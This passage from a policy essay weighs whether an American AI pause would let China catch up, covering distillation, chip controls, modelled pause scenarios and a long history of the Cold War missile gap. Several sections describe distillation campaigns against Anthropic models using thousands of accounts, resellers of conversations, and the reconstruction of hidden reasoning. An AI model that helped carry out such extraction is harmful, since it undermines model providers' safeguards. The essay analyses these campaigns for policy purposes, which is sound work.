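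China's published plans mainly emphasise wide use of AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth one trillion yuan. Obsolete calculated that the industry target was only slightly above market forecasts for China, which suggests ordinary industrial growth more than a transformation of the economy. JPMorganChase reports that the latest Five-Year Plan treats AI as a way to upgrade industry and stresses self-reliance in chips. The bank sees the United States betting on the most capable models and China on adoption.

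China's conduct also suggests that its government does not believe in a sprint to superhuman AI. If it did, it would have good reason to let its companies buy every H200 that Washington would sell, but Beijing told them to wait. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad and the government might accept a short delay for the sake of later independence. The American commentator Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West, gave a more direct report. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, he described no state race for AGI and a quiet confidence that China could catch up afterwards. His account is second-hand, taken from a summary by the writer Gwern that Obsolete reprinted, and it predates DeepSeek's success.

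Some people in China do want AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has described it as his company's goal. Published plans can also hide secret ones, and a government can change its mind much faster than it can build a chip industry. But a secret state project on the scale of the leading American ones would have to rely on chips inside China, because it could hardly use chips rented from Oracle or from a Malaysian data centre without foreigners noticing. The best sign of a change of policy would be the government taking chips from several companies and concentrating them in one place.

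Public evidence supports the view that the Chinese state is trying to lead in AI by 2030, but it does not establish that Beijing runs a central project to build superhuman AI. A government would need better evidence than the commission published before basing its policy on the existence of such a project.

### Who makes the estimate in Washington

The main regular public judgment is the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress has required since the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, prepares it with all the intelligence agencies. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It attributed China's rapid adoption of AI to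 a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

US intelligence agencies gave AI much more space in their 2026 threat assessment than in the 2025 edition, but their judgment about China's goal hardly changed. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition had already described a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The AI section of the 2026 edition contains no figure for the American lead, no estimate of Chinese compute and no mention of AGI or a state project to build it. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies underestimated America's adversaries, but mainly on cyber attacks and Taiwan.

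President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, told the National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review intelligence priorities within 90 days. The review was meant to better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chip companies, which is a different task from measuring China's progress. A separate order came closer to that task. It gave the president's economic adviser 180 days to coordinate an assessment of American AI companies' competitive advantage, which could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity. That deadline fell in April 2025, after Biden had left office.

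President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency and others deadlines for changing how they buy, use, secure and staff AI. It also directs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported. The memorandum is addressed to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA, among others, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department publishes the government's tests of Chinese models.

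Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 deals more directly with foreign progress. It recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the Commerce Department's testing centre and White House offices jointly collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also recommends regular assessments comparing how far American, competing and adversary security forces have adopted AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying the possible path to AGI and what adversaries might do with it.

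These texts give several agencies a part of the estimate, but the government has published none of the numbers needed to decide on a pause. It has released no estimate of the lead in months that covers unreleased Chinese systems, no range of probabilities around one, and no count of Chinese compute by channel. It has also not published a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal agreed judgment on a question, about China's progress towards superhuman AI, and outsiders do not know whether one exists. NSM-25 had a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of AI, and the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more detail in classified briefings. Members of Congress and the public therefore have to debate a pause using figures from think tanks, companies and newsletters, and officials may or may not have a much better estimate.

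## What happens to the rival when the leader slows

Every calculation so far has assumed that Chinese companies keep their present speed while American ones slow down. If that speed comes partly from the American companies, a pause would slow China too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a government planning to slow down should ask how large the gap would be if it did. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States.

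ChinaTalk calls the American contribution drafting, after the racing cyclist who rides behind another and keeps up while spending far less energy.

### How Chinese companies draft

Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's outputs, is the channel with the most public evidence. American companies improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, they now spend more than half of their compute on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can save compute by training on the successful solutions and skipping most of the failures. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples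 from the company's strongest model.

According to Anthropic's first report, which policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba was responsible for 151 million, most of them aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

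The number of messages is a poor guide to how much a company learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns in Anthropic's first report very mixed, and says that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. The benefit also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distill because they lack good data, while the AI divisions of large technology companies can use data from their other businesses.

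Methods spread between companies faster than they used to. In the tests behind SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, each generation of open models took half as long to catch up as the one before. The follower also saves compute because it can go straight to methods American companies have already shown to work.

Training material also gets cheaper with time. Developers buy specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. American companies pay a premium for the newest ones, which the sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical companies, one of which waits a few months, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

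The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage as another way around China's shortage of compute. Espionage can yield at most what the leader already has, and the same is true of distillation, borrowed methods and second-hand data. Once the leader stops advancing, the rival therefore has less and less to gain from any of them.

The American chips that Chinese companies use would run just as fast during an American pause. According to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, chips used remotely supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips supply another fifth. So even if China is becoming more reliant on American technology, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports, it doesn't follow that a pause would stop China.

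### What drafting is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of a 13-month lead, which 80,000 Hours likens to a fourfold increase in Chinese chips. Starting from that estimate, ChinaTalk thinks all forms of drafting together are worth somewhat more, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

The institute calibrated the 6.5 months partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, evidence that ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce. DeepSeek trained small models on the full output of a model it controlled, whereas Alibaba or Moonshot would be training a large model on answers from a foreign company that hides part of its model's reasoning. Their gain could be much smaller than DeepSeek's, or larger if the American model is much further ahead of the Chinese one.

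Other estimates are similar, though ChinaTalk says they vary a good deal. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Anthropic, which would benefit from the measures it recommends, claims that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the government closes the loopholes in chip controls and stops distillation. *America First*, an essay prompted by the release of Kimi K3, cites the researcher Gavin Leech's rough breakdown of the model's sources and concludes that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere. The essay says it is unclear how confident Leech is in his numbers.

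How compute converts into months of lead is a larger source of uncertainty. One way to check the value of drafting is to estimate the lead that 16 times the compute should give and subtract the measured gap of about seven months. The remainder is the help China gets from everything other than its chips, and its size depends heavily on the conversion.

| How compute converts into time | Lead from 16 times the compute | Left for drafting to explain |
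|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 13 months | 6 months |
| Compute needed for a given capability falls 16 times a year | 12 months | 5 months |
| Compute needed for a given capability falls 60 times a year | 8 months | 1 month |
| Ten times the compute is worth one to two years | 14 to 29 months | 7 to 22 months |

The two middle rows use the range that MIRI reported, and the last uses a rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten. If the compute needed for a given capability really falls by a factor of 60 each year, China hardly depends on following American progress, and an American pause would slow it very little.

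### Slowing development or delaying release

ChinaTalk compares two policies. The government could limit the compute companies use to build models or their use of AI to automate research. Or it could let them keep building but require them to hold new models back longer for testing.

A limit on compute shortens the American lead less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Under the institute's relation, halving American compute would have the same effect as doubling China's, and would cut the lead from 6.5 months to between 3.25 and 4.9. The lead would shrink only once if American compute then grew as fast as China's. If a cap froze American compute, the lead would shrink by up to another 3.25 months each time Chinese compute doubled.

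Limits on automated research are harder to assess because the relation between compute and capability is based on years when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems greatly speed up research, a country that forbids this use would lose more ground to a rival that allows it than the relation predicts. The rival would need systems capable of speeding up research, and publicly sold American coding models would be among the best material for building them.

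When American companies delay releases longer, their capabilities keep growing, but Chinese companies have to work from older models. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead internally, with a seven-month public gap and two months in which American companies hold their models back. If they hold each model for six months longer and China keeps its full speed, the public gap shrinks to one month while the internal gap stays at nine. If China loses three months of progress because it has fewer new models to copy, the public gap is four months and the internal gap is 12.

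If American labs withheld their newest models, tests of released models would make China appear to be catching up even when the American lead was steady or growing, and officials who relied on those tests might abandon the policy just as it was working. The withheld models would also be more attractive to steal, since they would contain months of progress that nobody could get any other way.

ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, and that release delays would probably preserve the true gap. In its view, this strengthens the case for the United States regulating without waiting for an agreement with China.

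### The six-month pause with a slower rival

If the rival's pace falls to a fraction r of normal, a pause of s months uses up r × s months of lead. In the invented example, the pause lasts six months and the lead is either two months or eight, so the leader is sure to stay ahead if r is below a third. The six-month pause then has an expected loss of 0.08 in both cases, and the government should choose it whatever the intelligence agencies report about the lead.

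An estimate that drafting is worth 6.5 months does not show that r would fall that far. A follower would still advance without drafting. If its compute grew as fast as the leader's, it would eventually return to the leader's normal speed, about 13 months behind where the leader would have been had it not paused. Losing drafting would therefore set China back by about 6.5 months once, and the effect on its pace depends on how much of that setback comes during the pause.

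| Share of the 6.5 months China loses during the pause | China's progress in six months | China's pace | Result if the lead was two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 100% | China ahead by 4 months |
| A quarter | 4.4 months | 73% | China ahead by 2.4 months |
| Half | 2.75 months | 46% | China ahead by 0.75 months |
| Three quarters | 1.1 months | 19% | United States ahead by 0.9 months |
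| All | None | 0% | United States ahead by 2 months |

China would have to lose about 62 per cent of the benefit, or four months of progress, for the pause to end with the two countries level.

Officials would not know this share in advance, but they could estimate d, the chance that a rival only two months behind would keep going at more than a third of its normal pace. The long pause then has an expected loss of 0.08 + 0.57 × p × d, where p is the chance of a two-month lead, and it beats the six-week pause if p × d is below about 0.16. If the rival never slowed, a government that put p at 0.5 would have to reject the long pause. If the rival might slow, the same government should take the long pause when it is at least 68 per cent confident that China would slow enough. At p = 0.25, it needs to be only about 37 per cent confident.

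How much a pause by the leader slows the rival depends on why the rival is so close. A pause would slow a rival that relies on copying much more than one with hidden chips. If an intelligence report found that China was only two months behind, officials should become less confident that a pause would slow it, unless they also had evidence of heavier copying. The short lead may mean that they have missed some of what China can do on its own.

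### A partial test in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese companies, and American developers strengthened their defences against distillation. American companies did not slow down, so these measures cannot show how China would respond to a pause, but they can give some idea of how much Chinese companies depended on rented computing capacity and distillation.

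The chip rules had visible effects within weeks. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive said the company's shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years.

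The likely loss is moderate if remote access supplies a quarter of Chinese compute. Under the institute's relation, losing all remote access would set China back 1.3 months, and losing the smuggled chips as well would set it back 2.8 months. The effect would vary widely between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. Moonshot and Z.ai also built some of the Chinese models closest to the frontier in 2026, so the effect on China's best models could be greater than on its total compute.

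Chinese companies have some ways around the rules. Middlemen may rent capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing could admit the H200 chips that are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Replacing American chips with Chinese ones will take longer. The memory manufacturer CXMT has begun making a type of fast memory that its South Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

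Anthropic says its new defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers recovered hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time before its changes and less than 1 per cent afterwards. Both companies are describing their own products, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. A 90 per cent cut from 180 million messages would still leave 18 million, more than the total in Anthropic's first report, and a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's mathematics experiment.

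Some data reaches Chinese developers through resellers. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of these also sell their customers' prompts and the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks easier to stop than this trade in conversations. Hiding a model's reasoning is also an incomplete defence. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.

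Test scores cannot yet show the effect, because the Chinese models released by November had mostly been in training before the new rules. Tom's Hardware does not explain how it reached its projection of up to nine months. If the gap did grow from 6.5 to nine months over half a year, China would have advanced by 3.5 months, or 58 per cent of its normal pace. With a two-month lead, a six-month pause would be safe only if China advanced at a third of its normal pace or less. But a pause would also cut off new methods and models to copy, so it might slow China more than these measures did.

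If anti-distillation measures work, China falls further behind before any pause begins, but it also gains less from American companies' work and so slows less when they stop. The United States could have a 13-month lead over a rival that keeps its speed, or a 6.5-month lead over one that slows sharply, but it could not expect both the longer lead and the sharp slowdown.

### Why China might keep going

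The strongest evidence that Chinese progress would not slow sharply during an American pause comes from coding. American developers can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees what it does, including the files it edits and the tests it runs. Chinese companies can train on those actions, check the code by running it and then apply their own reinforcement learning. American companies would presumably keep selling their existing models during a pause, so Chinese companies could still get this training material.

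Chinese developers also devise their own methods. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, described DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the processing and memory a model needs and which Z.ai has adopted. Moonshot has a design that lets a model handle up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at much lower cost. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that distillation can improve models only so far and does not fully explain China's progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that copied data gives a model a very good start on reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

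AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese companies innovate, but mostly to build products that imitate American ones. It reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking difficult. The Information reported instead that ByteDance imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

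If Zhang is right, China could nearly catch up during a pause by copying the leader, then slow down once it had nothing newer to copy. The leader would still be ahead when the pause ended, but would have almost no lead left for a later emergency. This would be safer than being overtaken, but much less safe than keeping the earlier lead.

Chinese companies would keep what they have already learned from American models. A model that learned to solve problems from Claude's answers can generate training data for its own successor, and its developer can use it to write code and run experiments. ByteDance's ban allows its researchers to distil the company's own models. Over a six-month pause, these benefits might keep China above a third of its normal pace. They would matter less over two years if Chinese companies had learned particular skills from American models but not how to do better research.

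A pausing leader might lose money and people too. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose money but doubts that the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese competitors. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they start from a weak position. Researchers may be harder to replace than customers. A Shanghai investor worries that Chinese engineers without chips will change jobs or leave the country, and engineers at American companies might do the same if a pause left them without frontier work. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration is already pushing Chinese AI talent out of the United States.

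### Whether American racing makes Beijing race

Following a leader affects how fast China can go, but its government also chooses how hard to push. Some American writers argue that the United States is creating the race it fears. There is some evidence that American progress draws Chinese companies into the race. AI Under Heaven cites a source who believes that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis at the time, and ChatGPT persuaded its founder that language models were a good bet.

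American restrictions have also had an effect, mainly on chips. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* includes Steve Hsu's report that many people in China told him American chip controls had only helped Chinese companies. Beijing's decision to hold back purchases of the H200 also suggests that the controls strengthened its wish for self-reliance. This is weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superhuman AI. Brookings says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to follow fast and compete on applications. If the United States slowed, a government with that plan would have less to follow and little reason to push ahead alone.

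The opposite view, from Noahpinion, is that China would be much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities were comfortably ahead. Nobody has tested either claim, because the United States has never slowed its AI development and watched what China did.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's proposal were hostile. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", and the Global Times had earlier presented American talk of slowing down as a way to contain China. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, argues that China takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

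The American campaign against distillation makes that reading more persuasive in China. Chinese officials now describe a ban on distillation as an unfair trading practice, and China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models. A commentary from Fudan University discusses the Frontier Model Forum, which American companies founded in 2023 to advance safety research. The companies have since used it to detect Chinese distillation, which was not part of its stated agenda. Chinese readers who see these companies use one body for both safety and competition have some reason to doubt that an appeal for restraint is only about safety.

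Measures that make it safer for the United States to pause alone may make Beijing less likely to join a pause. A government that expects to slow down alone should care more about holding China back, while one that hopes for a joint pause has to consider how Beijing will see its measures.

Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change China's policy of releasing model weights openly. Based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, she expects it would close off its models before sharing what had happened. American analysts would then lose the public models they now use to measure China's progress, at a time when both governments would likely be considering a pause.

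## The missile gap and how far the comparison holds

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap. No such gap existed, and the United States was ahead by 1961, probably as early as 1959. Several writers now think Washington is making the same mistake about Chinese AI. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who say pacing would let China win the race misread Beijing's capabilities. The missile gap is a useful check on such claims because the CIA has since declassified its estimates, the dissents and a later count of the missiles the Soviets had.

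### The bomber gap and Sputnik

In the mid-1950s, American officials feared, on very little evidence, that the Soviet Union was building a larger force of long-range bombers than their own. The military writer John D. Gresham notes that, as late as 1956, most of what the West knew about the Soviet interior came from a few short flights across the border and from wartime German maps and photographs. That July, the CIA began flying U-2 spy planes deep into Soviet territory, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Within weeks, their photographs had shown that this "bomber gap" did not exist.

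The next alarm lasted much longer. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October, a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. According to David (2020), American intelligence had missed almost every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including these two. It did have some information. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode by Bird and Bird, records that a U-2 had photographed the test range from a distance three weeks before the announcement. But analysts who have just missed a real advance have good reason to fear missing the next one.

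In November 1957, a committee of private experts under H. Rowan Gaither gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report on how well the country could survive a nuclear attack. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. Eisenhower rejected most of the proposals, but newspapers published the gist within weeks. The following August, Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of the "missile gap", and the phrase remained in use.

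### The forecasts and the missiles

In December 1957, the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have up to 10 prototype ICBMs sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958, they judged that Soviet industry could field 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. From February 1960, they forecast the number of launchers, because a missile without a launcher is no threat. The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers that CIA analysts later concluded the Soviets had.

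| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 missiles | – | – | 4 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 missiles | – | – | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 250 | 38 |
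| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 350 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | Between the services' figures | About 200 | About 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | That month | 10–25 | – | – | 4 in mid-1961 |

Most of the figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history that two CIA analysts wrote in the early 1970s and the agency released four decades later. In February 1960, the Army and Navy accepted the majority's range but preferred its lower end.

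Nearly every forecast was too high. Only a few months before mid-1960, the agencies estimated that the Soviets would have 35 launchers by then, but the Soviets did not have that many until about mid-1962. The February 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was too high by more launchers but by a smaller ratio, because the Soviets did eventually build a larger force. It was four to five times the true number, compared with nearly nine times for mid-1960.

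In August 1960, most U.S. intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviets had only "a few" launchers, perhaps ten. They disagreed so sharply about future numbers that they printed three separate forecasts and 36 dissenting footnotes. The gap that alarmed the public was mostly a forecast of what the Soviets would have in two or three years.

The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, but later accounts often say that it found four. The figure of four comes from the CIA's later reconstruction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* takes the claim from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time and put the American force at about 40 ICBMs. The United States had a clear lead by either count.

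### Why the estimates were too high

The analysts estimated how much Soviet factories were producing from how much they could produce. In the February 1960 estimate, the low forecast assumed the output of one missile plant and the high forecast assumed two. The Air Force's 1957 forecast of 500 missiles by 1960 also rested on the capacity of Soviet plants, according to a Russian summary of a *Foreign Policy* article by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika.

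The analysts also had good reason to think the Soviets would fill the launchers. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and the analysts reasoned that no country would keep testing a missile it did not mean to deploy. They got many of the technical details right, including the weight of the rocket and its warhead. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon. Its fuel had to stay extremely cold, crews could not leave it in the missile for long, and each site needed a great deal of support equipment. The Soviet leadership decided to deploy very few and wait for a better missile, but no American source reported that decision.

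Some of the evidence correctly suggested that the Soviet missile programme was moving more slowly than forecast. In August 1959, a panel of missile experts compared Soviet tests with its forecast from the previous November. It had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July, but by August the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped calling it a crash effort. Even so, the panel still assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, and it thought they might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

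Analysts then had to assess the areas that nobody had photographed. In early 1960, a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range, and rated four others possible and none probable. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, also asked American contractors how much construction a missile force involved. They calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 building workers, and they could find no sign of such a workforce. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and the U-2 had still not covered large parts of the Soviet Union.

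A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly photographs without missiles should have counted as evidence. Suppose U-2 flights had covered 30 per cent of the places where the Soviets could have put missiles, and the Soviets chose their sites without regard to the flights. The chance that the planes would miss all of n sites is 0.7 to the power n, which is 70 per cent for one site, 24 per cent for four and 3 per cent for ten. The photographs were therefore strong evidence against a large force but weak evidence against a small one. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force could still argue that the missiles were in the areas the planes had not covered, since Soviet radar tracked the flights and the Soviets could have chosen sites to avoid them.

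The agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims. Inlow thought the February 1960 estimate was controversial mainly because they could not agree whether Moscow wanted military superiority, a strong deterrent, or a modest force with most of the effort going into space. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed the Soviets wanted decisive superiority and based his forecasts on that belief. With so little evidence about launch sites, each agency's forecasts depended heavily on its view of Soviet intentions.

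The Air Force also had a budgetary reason to forecast a large Soviet missile force, because it operated the American bombers and ICBMs and a greater threat strengthened its claim on money. Its forecasts for later years were consistently the highest. It guarded its list of suspected launch sites so closely that an Air Force colonel who chaired the agencies' joint missile committee had to ask his own service for it in writing. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money, so their lower forecasts also served their interests, though those forecasts proved more accurate. Budgets don't explain every high forecast, since the State Department bought no missiles and its forecasts in June 1961 were still higher than the CIA's.

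The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959, he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Proctor and Inlow accepted the claim as fact in a paper they wrote that June. The bluff worked because listeners could not check it and because it matched what they already feared.

The missile gap also became a political issue in the United States. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that the Soviets would have as many as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones. Senators including Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington attacked the administration for falling behind. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, explaining that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The new method was better, but senators suspected a trick, and Johnson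 opened a hearing a week later to find out why the "yardstick" had changed. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that showed no deployed missiles, but he would not reveal the flights to defend himself.

Kennedy kept claiming there was a missile gap during the 1960 campaign, even after military officers and the CIA director, Allen Dulles, had briefed him that summer. Historians have argued over whether he knew the claim was false. The CIA's forecast at the time was 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so he would not have learned from a briefing based on it that the gap was imaginary.

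### How the estimate came down

On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected launch sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Three months later, a secret American satellite called Corona returned its first film. That one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though with less detail.

In October 1960, a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed many officials and technicians. American analysts gradually worked out what had happened from radio reports, an unusual number of flights to the test range and human sources. They learned that the Soviets were developing a replacement for the SS-6, which weakened the assumption behind the forecasts. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the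 missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a huge programme that barely existed.

The agencies lowered their estimate more slowly than the evidence came in. In June 1961, most of them still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. They wrote that they could not tell whether they lacked evidence because the Soviets had hidden their missiles well or because there were few. Analysts identified two ICBM complexes in satellite photographs from June and July, and as coverage grew, they found that other suspected sites were either not missile sites or only in an early stage of construction. In September, the 1959 panel of missile experts met again, with mostly new members, and concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational. The agencies published their own figure of 10 to 25 the same month, and Alsop reported the news in his column four days later.

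Bird and Bird say the analysts had to prove a negative, which they think required full coverage of every possible launch site. Satellites came close enough to full coverage to settle the question because missile complexes are large, fixed and in the open. Even so, correcting the error took four years from Sputnik's launch.

### What the alarm cost

After the Soviet tests and Sputnik, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. It also expanded science teaching and student aid, so some of the spending had uses beyond weapons. The main weapon was the Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could launch from an underground silo within minutes. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles on its Polaris submarines.

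The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American sprint also hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. This is plausible, though the Soviets were already developing two replacements for the SS-6, so both countries would probably have had fast missiles soon anyway.

Defence Secretary Robert McNamara gave the best-known account of the build-up in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. When he took office in January 1961, he said, the Soviets had very few ICBMs but had the industry to build many more. Washington had no evidence that they planned to do so, but because nobody could be certain, he planned for the worst plausible case and ordered a large increase in Minuteman and Polaris missiles. The Soviets did not build the force he had feared in those years, and the United States ended up with more weapons than it needed.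 He added that the American build-up had helped cause the later Soviet one. McNamara defended the decision as reasonable given what he knew, but said he would have built a smaller force if he had had better information about Soviet plans.

President Johnson drew a similar lesson that year from the satellite photographs. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said, and he thought the photographs had justified the space programme many times over.

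It is less clear than these remarks suggest that the false gap caused the build-up. The Eisenhower administration had already planned hundreds of Minuteman missiles. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no evidence of a large Soviet effort, and the intelligence agencies confirmed this in September, yet the Kennedy administration approved most of the force after that. The historian Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), put much weight on bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. Kennedy had also campaigned on the gap, so he could hardly announce a small missile programme as soon as he learned that there was none. The alarm probably made a large force easier to approve and harder to cut, but it does not by itself explain the force's size.

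By McNamara's own account, he knew by 1961 that the Soviets had few missiles, and he expanded the American arsenal to insure against a force they might build later. Even a perfect count of Soviet launchers would not have changed that decision. He needed to know what Soviet leaders planned, and satellite photographs could not show that.

### What carries over to AI

People who warn about Chinese AI often have something to gain from the warning. Transformer points to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021, it declared that China's progress should concern all Americans. It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial AI companies. Three years later, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington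 think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap", according to Obsolete. If he meant that China had more computing power, his claim conflicts with the estimates that American companies have roughly nine to 16 times as much.

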